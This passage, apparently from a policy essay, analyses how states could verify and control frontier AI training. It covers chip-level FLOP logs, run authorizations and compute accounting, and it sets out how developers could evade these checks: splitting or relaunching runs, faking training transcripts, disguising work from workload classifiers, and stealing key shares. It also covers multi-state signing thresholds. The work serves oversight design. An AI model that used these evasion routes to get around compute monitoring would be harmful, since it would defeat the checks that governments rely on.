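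A matching hash shows only that the code is what the states approved, so someone has to read the code beforehand to check that it is harmless. Even a small bug fix changes the hash, so if the developer makes one in the second week, the run stops until enough states have signed again. Petrie and Aarne describe an approach that could avoid this, in which developers can use the chips only through an agreed software framework. The framework offers a limited set of operations and may require developers to declare the model's dimensions at the start. The states could approve the framework once, and then a range of settings for each run.

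Hashing the data in advance works for a fixed collection of text but not for reinforcement learning, whose data do not exist when the states sign. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) found no obvious way to extend advance commitments to this kind of training. The run description could instead contain a hash of the program that sets and marks the tasks. The states would then know how the developer meant to train the model, but not what data the training would produce.

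### Counting FLOP across many chips

The FLOP budget looks like the easiest field to check, since each guarantee processor can estimate its own chip's operations from performance counters, the instructions it receives or its power use. The hard part is deciding which chips' operations belong to which model. A developer could claim that 80% of a data centre was serving customers and 20% was training, when all of it was working on one run. Petrie and Aarne's solution is to follow the data and count every operation that could have influenced them:

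1. The owner turns every chip off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Each guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever a chip sends data, its processor attaches a log of every chip whose work could have affected those data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

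Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | Log of chip A | Log of chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

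The total is 3,000, which is correct. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The error would grow quickly because chips in a training run exchange results after every batch. Two chips adding each other's totals would turn 3,000 into more than 10^26 after 75 exchanges, without doing any more work. Keeping the higher count for each chip avoids this because a chip's count only rises, so the higher figure already includes the lower one.

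The log takes 28 bytes per chip, or 2.8 megabytes for 100,000 chips. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes for a million chips insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. But chips that share the work on one layer of a model also exchange many smaller messages, and attaching the whole log to each of those could be a burden. They suggest that some points in the network could summarise the counts for a group of chips.

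A chip that sends a long stream of data could perform more operations after its processor has sent the log. The processor therefore adds an allowance for these operations to the count in advance and stops the stream if the chip exceeds that allowance. This makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up because the other processors keep the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

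The method can overcount by much more if the owner skips the first step, because the log includes everything a chip has done since its memory was last cleared, including work unrelated to the model. If 100,000 chips had spent a month serving customers at the same speed as in training, they would add about 10^26 FLOP to the count for their next job. The method can also undercount, because a chip that never sends a result does not appear in any other log. Failed attempts to generate training data could go uncounted this way, although the European Commission's rules would count them.

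The signers also have to agree on what one operation is, since chips perform more operations per second when they use shorter numbers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts either the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If equivalence is proportional to the length of the numbers, a 32-bit operation counts as two and an 8-bit operation still counts as one, so a developer cannot lower the count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations.

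### One large run presented as several small ones

Turning a chip off clears its memory, but not the disks where the developer has saved the model. A developer could train up to the limit, save the weights, restart the chips and reload the weights with the count back at zero. Petrie and Aarne would let an honest developer export the weights with a signed certificate containing the FLOP log, so that the count continues when training resumes. A dishonest developer could discard the certificate and present the weights as new training data.

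Shavit's remedy is to require every run to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short seed. An inspector can repeat the calculation, and nobody could find a seed that produces a trained model. This works for new models, but it would forbid honest developers from improving old ones. A run description for further training would therefore have to name the earlier model and include its FLOP count.

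The developer could still hide the results of earlier training in the new run's data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. In the first, an auditor inspects samples of the data, confirms that people produced them and publishes a hash of the data, which the guarantee processor compares with the hash of what it receives. Confirming that people produced the samples gets harder as AI models write more of the text on the internet. In the second, the processor accepts data only if an auditor or a public blockchain recorded their hash some months earlier. The processor could accept small amounts without this wait, as long as it kept a running total. At one megabyte a day, smuggling in a trillion one-byte weights would take more than 2,700 years.

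With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted a model of 10^27 FLOP would need ten runs, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take at least 30 months. The computing itself would add almost ten months on 100,000 H100s. Without the delay, the project would take only those ten months, so the rule would make it about four times as long. This is useful because it gives other states time to notice. But a developer could keep its chips busy during the delays by training four models in rotation, so the rule would slow every model without reducing the total amount of training.

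A developer could also split a run across several places at once. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder this, because the chips exchange results so often. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more worried. They expect a state hiding a forbidden run to spread it over many sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, using training methods designed for distributed runs. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the example run.

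One of their more promising remedies is to restrict the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could, for example, have fast connections inside but only a slow one to the outside. Answering a customer requires sending only a few bytes per token out of the group, whereas sharing a full update to a trillion weights requires sending about two terabytes, at two bytes per weight. That would take about 11 minutes at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft treaty treats separate machines as one cluster. Developers can compress updates or send them less often, so the restriction would slow distributed training but might not stop it.

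The draft treaty goes further and bans any group of chips outside monitored sites that has more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take almost 500 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes could not hold a trillion two-byte weights.

### Checking the computation itself

The FLOP count measures how much work the chips do, but the states also need to know whether it is the work they approved. Petrie and Aarne's most exact method is a declared compute graph, a list of mathematical operations and data transfers that shows how the run produces each block of numbers. The developer can submit the graph in advance, so the states can examine it before they sign. Advance submission suits a run authorization very well, but it does not work for every model. A "mixture of experts" model, for example, sends each token through a few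 of its many parts, chosen according to the data. For such models, the developer would have to declare each operation as the chip performs it.

The guarantee processor can then repeat a very small random sample of the operations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a chip processes ten kernels (small programs that each perform one step of the work) per second, or about 25 million in a 29-day run. If a developer misdeclared 1% of them and the processor checked one in 10,000, it would find about 25 false declarations on every chip. Storing the complete graph is harder. At ten kilobytes per second for each chip, 100,000 chips would generate about 2.5 petabytes in total, so the processors would have to summarise it during the run.

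Workload classifiers require less cooperation. They use measurements such as power consumption, memory use and traffic between chips to estimate what kind of work is under way. This might distinguish training from serving customers, but the result is only a probability. A developer whose harmless work triggered an alarm might have to reveal trade secrets to clear itself, and a hostile one could adjust a forbidden run until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would make such adjustments harder, but rival states would be reluctant to install a secret program in their data centres. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements like power consumption would be reliable against a state. Keeping old measurements and re-examining them with each new classifier might be a better deterrent, since a cheat cannot know what later versions will detect.

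Shavit proposes a third method, the training transcript. The chips pause at random moments and record a hash of the weights in their memory. The developer keeps the settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the model saved during the run. To check the transcript, inspectors choose a few pairs of consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and see whether they get nearly the same weights. Small variations in the hardware make even identical runs produce different weights, so the match is never exact. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about a month.

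Researchers have found ways to fake such transcripts and fool the original test, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed detecting specially designed code and data among the main research challenges. A run authorization would help because the developer would have to commit to the data and settings before the run began. Nobody knows at that point what weights the chips will later record, so the developer cannot prepare a false history that leads to them.

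| Method | What a successful check shows | When the result is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared compute graph | The chips performed these operations on these data | Before or during the run | Large records, and no complete advance graph for some models |
| Workload classifier | The work is probably of a certain kind | During the run | A developer can disguise the work |
| Training transcript | These data and settings probably produced these weights | Mostly after the run | A convincing fake may be possible |

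With transcripts, inspectors need to visit very few chips. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 H100s, examining about 60 of them a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run that reaches twice a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. But inspectors would mostly find violations after they had happened. To stop a run partway, the states could issue each new operating licence only after seeing evidence that the work so far matches the run description.

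None of these methods show what the owner's other chips are doing, so a developer could follow an approved description while training a second model on those chips. Scher and Thiergart call the solution compute accounting, in which the owner accounts for so much chip time that too little remains for a forbidden run. An owner of 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to account for at least 92% of the total. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the figure would be more than 99%.

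That leaves little room for mistakes. Dean and Larsen propose that AI systems and people sort a company's logged workloads into research that makes AI more capable and everything else. They argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That error is very good for a public report on how a company divides its computing, but an owner of 100,000 H100s could use it to hide 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year. This is below a limit of 10^26 FLOP but more than seven times a limit of 10^25.

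### What the size limit misses

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). An authorization scheme with a 10^26 FLOP limit would therefore have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models without authorization.

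Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said that a regulatory limit of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models if used on its own, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June, as 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). With the lower limit, signing states would have to judge far more than the five to twenty runs a year that Belfield expected, because a run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 10,000 H100s for a month and many more developers could afford one.

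backslashN considers the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because dangerous training may soon fit on hardware that nobody monitors. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but not all, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26. On that view, what matters is how much computing the dangerous abilities require, and nobody outside the companies knows this very well. Nesov's guess is that even with the latest improvements, a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. If so, a 10^26 limit would only just catch it, and would probably miss it after another year of progress.

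That progress comes from both better data and better models. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared public datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the required computing fell by a factor of about 44 in six years, nearly halving every year. At that rate, a state that wanted its limit to keep covering models as capable as those that take 10^26 FLOP today would have to lower it to about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in six years. A developer could complete a run of that size in a month with 2,200 H100s.

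The true rate for large models may be faster. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help little in small runs but much more in large ones, a difference that small experiments would not show.

A fixed limit also doesn't account for training that someone else has already done. A developer who downloads a published model doesn't have to repeat its original training, and the FLOP log on the developer's chips starts at zero. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate limit for further training of models that existed before the treaty. They would prohibit new runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, but would cap further training of a pre-treaty model at 10^23. They also define a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large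 searches for the best settings.

The states could also limit the result of training instead of the computation used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A guarantee processor could in principle stop a run when the loss fell to the level in the run description. The states would not have to revise that level each time developers found a more efficient method. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities, and the states would still need a FLOP limit or direct tests for the later stages.

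A FLOP limit still seems useful for deciding which runs to review, but it becomes a worse measure of danger every year unless the states keep lowering it. If every state had to agree to each change, any one of them could block a lower limit.

### Judging a run without learning its secrets

The signers cannot judge a run from its hash alone, but the full run description contains some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

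One compromise is Shavit's trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first submits hashes of the code, data and settings, and later loads the files themselves into the cluster. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, runs agreed tests on them and reports the results. In Baker and colleagues' design, the side doing the checking supplies, secures and operates the chips, while the developer's side controls the building around them, including everything that leaves it. If each test reports only "pass" or "fail", thirty tests reveal 30 bits, which is less information than four typed letters take up.

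The developer might want to read the tests before they are run, in case one of them searches for a particular secret. But a developer who knows the tests can prepare code and data that will pass them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some tests hidden from the developer while restricting what those tests can do, for example by allowing them to run a model but not to read individual weights.

There is no finished model to test before the run, so the states could sign in stages. A first authorization might cover 10^25 FLOP, after which the developer would load the unfinished model into the trusted cluster and the states would decide whether to authorize the next part. On 100,000 H100s, the first stage would take about three days, so even a one-week review would be a long interruption.

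Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the need for a shared building. A Schnorr signature is based on a simple interactive zero-knowledge proof, in which the prover sends R, the checker picks c at random, and the prover replies with s. Without the private key, the prover could reply correctly only by guessing c in advance, so a correct reply is convincing when the numbers are large. The checker still learns nothing about the key, because anyone can make up a record that looks just like a real one by choosing c and s first and then calculating R. With the small numbers used earlier, choosing c = 5 and s = 5 gives R = 8 without using the private key, 7.

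Cryptographers can prove much more complicated statements by translating a calculation into equations and proving that they know a solution. A developer might prove that a model with a certain hash came from the approved code and data, in no more than 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, without revealing the code, data or model. But in 2023 Shavit judged such methods far too inefficient for the largest training runs. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the calculation, proving one run would take as much computing as 1,000 runs.

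Proving a small statement takes much less computation than proving the whole run. A developer could commit to the number of weights P and the number of tokens D, then prove that 6 × P × D is below the limit without revealing either number. The states would learn the approximate size of the run but not how the developer had balanced model size against the amount of data. The proof would not show that the developer later used those numbers, so the guarantee processor would still have to check them during the run. Petrie and Aarne compare this kind of automatic check to a zero-knowledge proof backed by hardware. The check takes far less computation than a mathematical proof of the whole run, but the signers have to trust the sealed device.

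Both kinds of proof work only for rules that someone can write as a program. For example, a program can check that the data contain none of 10,000 listed files, although states might not want to show one another the list if the files explain how to make weapons. The rule that a model will not help anyone make a weapon can't be written as a program. A trusted cluster is probably more useful for judging that, because experts can run ordinary tests there and argue about the results. But Baker and colleagues count building such clusters among the tasks that states would have to complete first.

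## How many states must sign

However well the states test a run, some will misjudge it. The m-of-n rule determines how many misjudgements are enough to produce a wrong decision. Most proposals don't specify m and n. Petrie and colleagues, for example, suggest that licences could need signatures from all of a set of governments or from a majority, but these two rules fail in very different ways.

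### Approving and blocking

If n states hold key shares, any m of them can approve a run, and any n − m + 1 can block it by refusing, because only m − 1 possible signers remain. Each additional signature required for approval therefore reduces the number of states needed to block a run by one.

Suppose five states judge every run independently, and each is wrong one time in ten, whether the run is dangerous or harmless. A wrongful approval then takes m mistakes, and a wrongful block takes n − m + 1. Under a three-of-five rule, both take three. There are ten ways to pick three states out of five and five ways to pick four, so the chance of at least three mistakes is

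10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Rule | Refusals that block | Dangerous runs approved | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

At the top of Belfield's range, the states would decide on twenty runs a year. Suppose two were dangerous and eighteen harmless. Under a three-of-five rule, the states would approve a dangerous run about every 60 years and block a harmless one every six or seven years. Under a four-of-five rule, they would approve a dangerous run about every 1,100 years but block three harmless runs every two years. If approval had to be unanimous, they would approve a dangerous run once in 50,000 years and block seven harmless runs every year.

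A developer can also apply again after a refusal. If every review of a dangerous run were independent, twenty applications would have about a 16% chance of producing at least one approval under three-of-five and a 0.9% chance under four-of-five. The states would need to limit repeat applications, or at least make sure each signer knew about earlier refusals.

### One optimist or one sceptic

The top row of the table is close to the present situation, in which any capable developer can go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this leads to too much action even if everyone means well. Sastry and colleagues cite its argument for shared control. In the paper's model, each actor's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. Because any actor can go ahead alone, the most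 optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. With five actors, the chance that someone takes it is 58%.

The same calculation works in reverse when everyone must agree. If the true value is +1, at least one of five veto holders will wrongly stop the action 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. They also mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, though others plainly serve national interests.

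They find that a majority vote does well in both cases. With the same five actors, a three-of-five rule reduces either error to about 3%, because the outcome depends on the middle estimate, which a single extreme view cannot change much.

A state with a veto could also correct for the problem on its own. Its refusal matters only when every other state has approved, and their approval is some evidence that the refusal is mistaken. In one version of the model, four actors who can each act alone should do so only if they estimate the value at more than 1, rather than 0. By symmetry, four veto holders should refuse only if they estimate it at less than −1. This correction works only for states that want what is best for everyone, as the model assumes. A government that refuses in order to win a trade concession has no reason to apply it.

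Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record fits this argument poorly, since much progress came from people who acted against the views of most of their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post in reply, adds examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman and warns that a general rule of conformity would slow progress everywhere. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that people already understand the dangers there.

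That objection counts against majority voting as well as unanimity. Most of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his proposal that doctors wash their hands, so he would have lost a vote among them. Signing states might likewise block a safer but unfamiliar training method because most of them shared a wrong assumption. The developer could usually return with better evidence, whereas the states might be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model. This seems a good reason to require more than one signature, but it does not justify requiring all of them.

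### Allies and shared mistakes

The percentages in the table depend on the five states making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that three of them are allies who always vote together, based on a single judgement that is wrong one time in ten. The other two still judge separately.

| Rule | Who can approve | Who can block | Dangerous runs approved | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
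| 3 of 5 | The alliance alone | The alliance alone | 10% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | The alliance with either other state | The alliance, or the other two together | 1.9% | 11% |
| 5 of 5 | Only all five together | The alliance, or either other state | 0.1% | 27% |

Under a three-of-five rule, the two states outside the bloc cannot change the outcome. Unanimity still protects best against dangerous runs, but with only three separate judgements instead of five, it lets through a hundred times as many as before. It also blocks fewer harmless runs.

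More signers can limit an alliance's power. When m of n states must sign, a bloc of b states can neither approve nor block a training run alone if m is greater than b but no greater than n − b. For a bloc of three, this requires at least seven signers. With nine signers, any threshold from four to six meets the condition for a bloc of three, but only a threshold of five meets it for a bloc of four. With five signers, a bloc of three can do at least one of the two alone at any threshold.

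States that are not allies will still make some of the same mistakes, because they read the same safety case and may run the same tests. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model this by giving every judge's error a shared part and a private part. Adding judges averages out the private part but not the shared one. With an unlimited number of judges and majority voting, the remaining error is

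Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where a is the accuracy of one judge, ρ is the correlation between judges' errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges who are right 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.25 leaves an error of 0.5%. A correlation of 0.6 leaves 4.9%, so endless judges would err about half as often as one.

Li and Hai measured such correlations using 174,384 votes by 28 AI language models to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated votes by the same model were almost identical, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than one vote. Correlations between governments could be higher or lower, but three states that rely on one intelligence service or one testing laboratory probably add little more than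 a single signer would.

Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be a bad sign when judges' errors are more closely linked on bad cases than on good ones. For example, if a developer had learned to cheat on a test that every signer used, a dangerous run might win all the signatures while an honest one won only most of them. The states would then gain more from using different tests than from raising m.

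### What a refusal costs

The best threshold depends on how the harm of approving a dangerous run compares with the harm of blocking a safe one. Li and Hai use a number, κ, that combines this comparison with how often bad cases occur. For training runs, κ is the odds that a proposed run is dangerous, multiplied by the first harm and divided by the second.

With the same five independent states, requiring a fourth signature changes the outcome only when exactly three states approve. This happens with 7.3% of harmless runs and 0.81% of dangerous ones, a ratio of nine, so the fourth signature is worth requiring when κ is above 9. By the same reasoning, the fifth is worth requiring when κ is above 729. If one proposed run in ten is dangerous, the odds are one to nine, so a wrongful approval has to be 81 times as bad as a wrongful block to justify requiring four signatures, and 6,561 times as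 bad to justify requiring all five. A government that fears human extinction would easily accept the larger figure, while one that expects, at worst, a costly wave of computer crime might reject even the smaller one.

In Li and Hai's data, choosing the threshold according to how serious each kind of error was reduced losses more than allowing for correlated errors did. They estimated the models' errors on half of the test cases and compared voting rules on the other half. Majority voting produced an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by the seriousness of errors reduced this to 52.50, and also allowing for correlations reduced it to 50.77.

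The harm of a wrongful refusal depends on what the refusal stops. Suppose one run in ten is dangerous and a wrongful approval is 200 times as bad as blocking one harmless run. Then κ is about 22 and the best rule is four-of-five. If a refusal instead stops every chip in the industry and does 100 times as much harm as blocking one run, κ falls to 0.22 and the best rule is three-of-five. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the best rule is two-of-five.

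By this reasoning, the three-of-three rule in Buterin's weekly licence looks risky. If each body mistakenly withheld its signature one week in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be 79%. Under a two-of-three rule, it would be about 1.5%. But Buterin wants a shutdown to be possible in a crisis, and a two-of-three rule would require two bodies to agree that there was a crisis.

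A state that doesn't respond has the same effect as one that refuses, because a chip cannot detect why a signature is missing. If each of five states independently missed the deadline one time in twenty, all five signatures would arrive on time 77% of the time, at least four would arrive 98% of the time, and at least three 99.9% of the time. If all five must sign, a lost key has the effect of a permanent refusal. An association of cryptographers had this problem in 2025, when one missing key made its election results unreadable.

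In Aarne and Petrie's scheme of signed rules, where new rules need every signature but extensions need fewer, the states have to choose a second threshold. The blocking formula applies here too. With three approvers, there are three choices:

- If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.
- If an extension takes two signatures, any two states can threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless the third gives in.
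- If it takes all three, any one of them can make that threat.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version of the rules they are running, though a state could claim to have lost the chips still running the old version. They also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting documents. They leave the details to further research.

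Another option is to keep the rules in force indefinitely and let owners ignore updates they dislike. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, because in practice the rules can only become more permissive. A state cannot take away what an owner already has by refusing to sign, but nobody can make the owner install a security fix either.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes it easier to lower a FLOP limit than to keep it low. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower a limit immediately and alone, but the new limit lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it by consensus. One refusal therefore restores the higher limit. Requiring unanimity to approve a training run helps prevent dangerous runs because one refusal stops the run, but requiring consensus to keep a lower limit can make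 such runs more likely.

### Why major states would want a veto

Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to demand a veto over new rules, regardless of the error calculations. If a majority or supermajority were enough to approve a rule, the other states could agree on one that slowed a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. They might do so over a political quarrel or to force a leading state to share its technology. A ban on discriminatory rules would help, but "do not disadvantage any particular state" is hard to express in a form that a chip can check.

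Aarne and Petrie also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since this could prevent one country from becoming too powerful. States might accept the risk of being outvoted if they did not know which of them would be. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept it, because they can already guess who would vote against them. The fallback rules for small computations would make losing a vote less damaging, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept losing frontier research indefinitely.

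A major state would like to be able to approve its own developers' training runs alone and to block a rival's runs alone. Major states can't all have both powers, because the rules would contradict each other as soon as one state approved a run that another refused. Under a mutual veto, each state can block its rivals' runs but they can also block its own, so a state that expects to lead may well prefer no agreement.

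If vetoes are unavoidable, there are good reasons to have few of them. Aarne and Petrie point out that a larger group of approvers is slower to agree and more likely to include a very risk-tolerant state. If each state had an independent 20% chance of opposing a useful restriction, three veto holders would block it 49% of the time, and nine would 87% of the time.

Scher and colleagues keep the Executive Council small for a similar reason, to make the agreement easier to change. They also give only two states a veto over individual runs. Every permitted run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, and either can refuse or demand changes. If each inspector independently made the wrong decision one time in ten, the pair would approve 1% of dangerous runs and block 19% of harmless ones.

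### Weighted votes and grouped signers

A rule can give a few states a veto without giving one to everyone, for example by giving states different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie mention this possibility, and think even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. If the chip counts signatures, it stores a number of votes beside each public key and adds up the votes of those who have signed.

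Suppose the United States and China have three votes each and five other states have one each, for a total of eleven. If approval requires nine votes, both major powers and at least three of the other five must sign. Either major power can therefore block a run, and so can any three of the others together. If each state has a 10% chance of misjudging any run, independently of the others, this rule approves about 0.009% of dangerous runs and blocks about 20% of harmless ones. If only the two major powers signed, those figures would be 1% and 19%. Adding the five states reduces wrongful approvals more than a hundredfold and barely increases wrongful blocks, but they would add no protection if they copied one of the major powers.

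Small changes in the numbers can shift power a great deal. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs at least n − k votes to block new rules, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number that approval requires (m in the notation used here). The correct minimum is n − k + 1. If approval takes eight of the eleven votes, a state needs four to block it, so the United States cannot do so alone with its three votes because the other states still have eight.

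The number of votes a state has can also be a poor guide to its influence. If three states have three, three and one votes, and approval takes four, any two of them can approve, so the state with one vote is as powerful as the others. Giving one state several votes does not add independent opinions either. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among independent representatives, but expect governments to make them vote together.

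To give important holders of a shared key more weight, Shamir assigns them more shares. Simmons objected that the most important people would then have the most secrets to protect, perhaps more than they could manage. He showed how to build ranks and groups into the geometry of a secret-sharing scheme instead, so that each participant needs only one share.

His grouped rule suits rival blocs well. In his example, a treaty permits an action only if two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one agree. If only one Russian agrees, the action is blocked even if the whole American team is in favour.

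Suppose each of two blocs has three signing states. Under an ordinary four-of-six rule, one bloc needs to win over only one member of the other to approve a run. Under a grouped rule that requires two signatures from each bloc, it needs to win over two. If all six states make independent mistakes at the usual rate, the grouped rule lets through 0.08% of dangerous runs instead of 0.13%, but blocks 5.5% of harmless runs instead of 1.6%, because two refusals in the same bloc are enough to block a run. The blocs would probably accept the extra refusals to avoid depending on one wavering ally.

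A rule based on rank might let any two vice presidents or any three senior tellers at a bank approve a transfer, and let a vice president take the place of a teller. Such a rule makes sense within one government, where two ministers might sign if the president could not be reached, but it is less useful between rival states. Simmons emphasises in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* that no party to a treaty can stand in for another, although each can choose its own internal rule for releasing its approval.

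### Who might hold a key

One advantage of giving keys to the states that could train dangerous models is that these states are fairly easy to identify. Among other objections to restricting a vote in this way, Bostrom and colleagues note that millions of people elsewhere may have to live with the result. The restriction also favours enthusiasts, they argue, since a country that thought the technology too dangerous to develop would have no vote. However, they see a case for excluding a state that could act but won't promise to respect the outcome. For AI chips, this might mean refusing a key to any state that kept a large stock of chips without the check.

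Adding less capable judges can make decisions worse. If three states each err independently 10% of the time, a two-of-three rule gives the wrong decision 2.8% of the time, whether the run should be approved or refused. Adding two states that err 30% of the time and moving to a three-of-five rule raises that to 3.7%. Shared access to independent experts and tests could close that gap, although it would also make the states' mistakes more alike. A neutral state with its own laboratory would be a more valuable addition than another close ally of an existing signer.

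Smaller countries still need a reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could act as one approver by splitting a single private key among its members, so that, for example, any 15 of 28 governments could produce the bloc's signature. Scher and colleagues would let selected countries take part in the Executive Council's debates and see sensitive information, but not vote. They leave open which states besides the United States and China might eventually join the council.

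Taiwan is a particularly difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections, in which it accepts international safeguards through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then have to follow the rules without holding a key, though its factories would give it other ways to influence decisions.

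The states could instead create one organisation to hold the only key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving a national regulator or treaty body the power to set FLOP quotas and issue licences. If a treaty body had that power, its member states could vote under any rule they chose, and could change the rule or admit new members without updating the chips. But the chips would accept the organisation's signature whether or not a vote had taken place, so a few officials with access to the key could approve a run that every member state had rejected.

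## Stolen, leaked and lost key shares

A signing rule's error rates mean little if spies hold some of the key shares. A spy who copies a share leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice. Under a five-of-nine rule, an intelligence service could copy shares from one government at a time and might have five within a decade. It could then sign approvals for its own training runs that the chips would accept.

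*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) models what cryptographers call a mobile attacker as a virus that moves through a network. It may infect every machine at some time, but only a limited fraction of them at once, because the owners find infections as fast as the virus spreads. Shamir's dealer could defeat it by issuing new shares of the same secret, but rival states have no dealer. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) shows how the holders can replace their shares without one.

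### Refreshing the shares

In a share refresh, each state draws a random curve that passes through zero at x = 0. It secretly sends every other state a point on that curve, and each state adds the points it has received to its old share. In the earlier three-of-five example, the private key was 13 and the shares lay on the curve 13 + 10x + 2x^2. Suppose the states' random curves add up to

g(x) = 3x + 5x^2

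again keeping only remainders after division by 17.

| State | Old share | Value of g | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

States 1, 3 and 5 have the same weights as before, so their new shares give

4 × 16 + 3 × 13 + 11 × 15 = 268

which still leaves 13. Now suppose a spy copied state 1's share before the refresh and the shares of states 3 and 5 after it. The spy calculates 4 × 8 + 3 × 13 + 11 × 15 = 236, which leaves 15, the wrong key.

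The public key in the chips does not have to change, because it depends only on the private key. In the example it stays 30 however often the states refresh, so they could refresh every week without sending anything to the chips.

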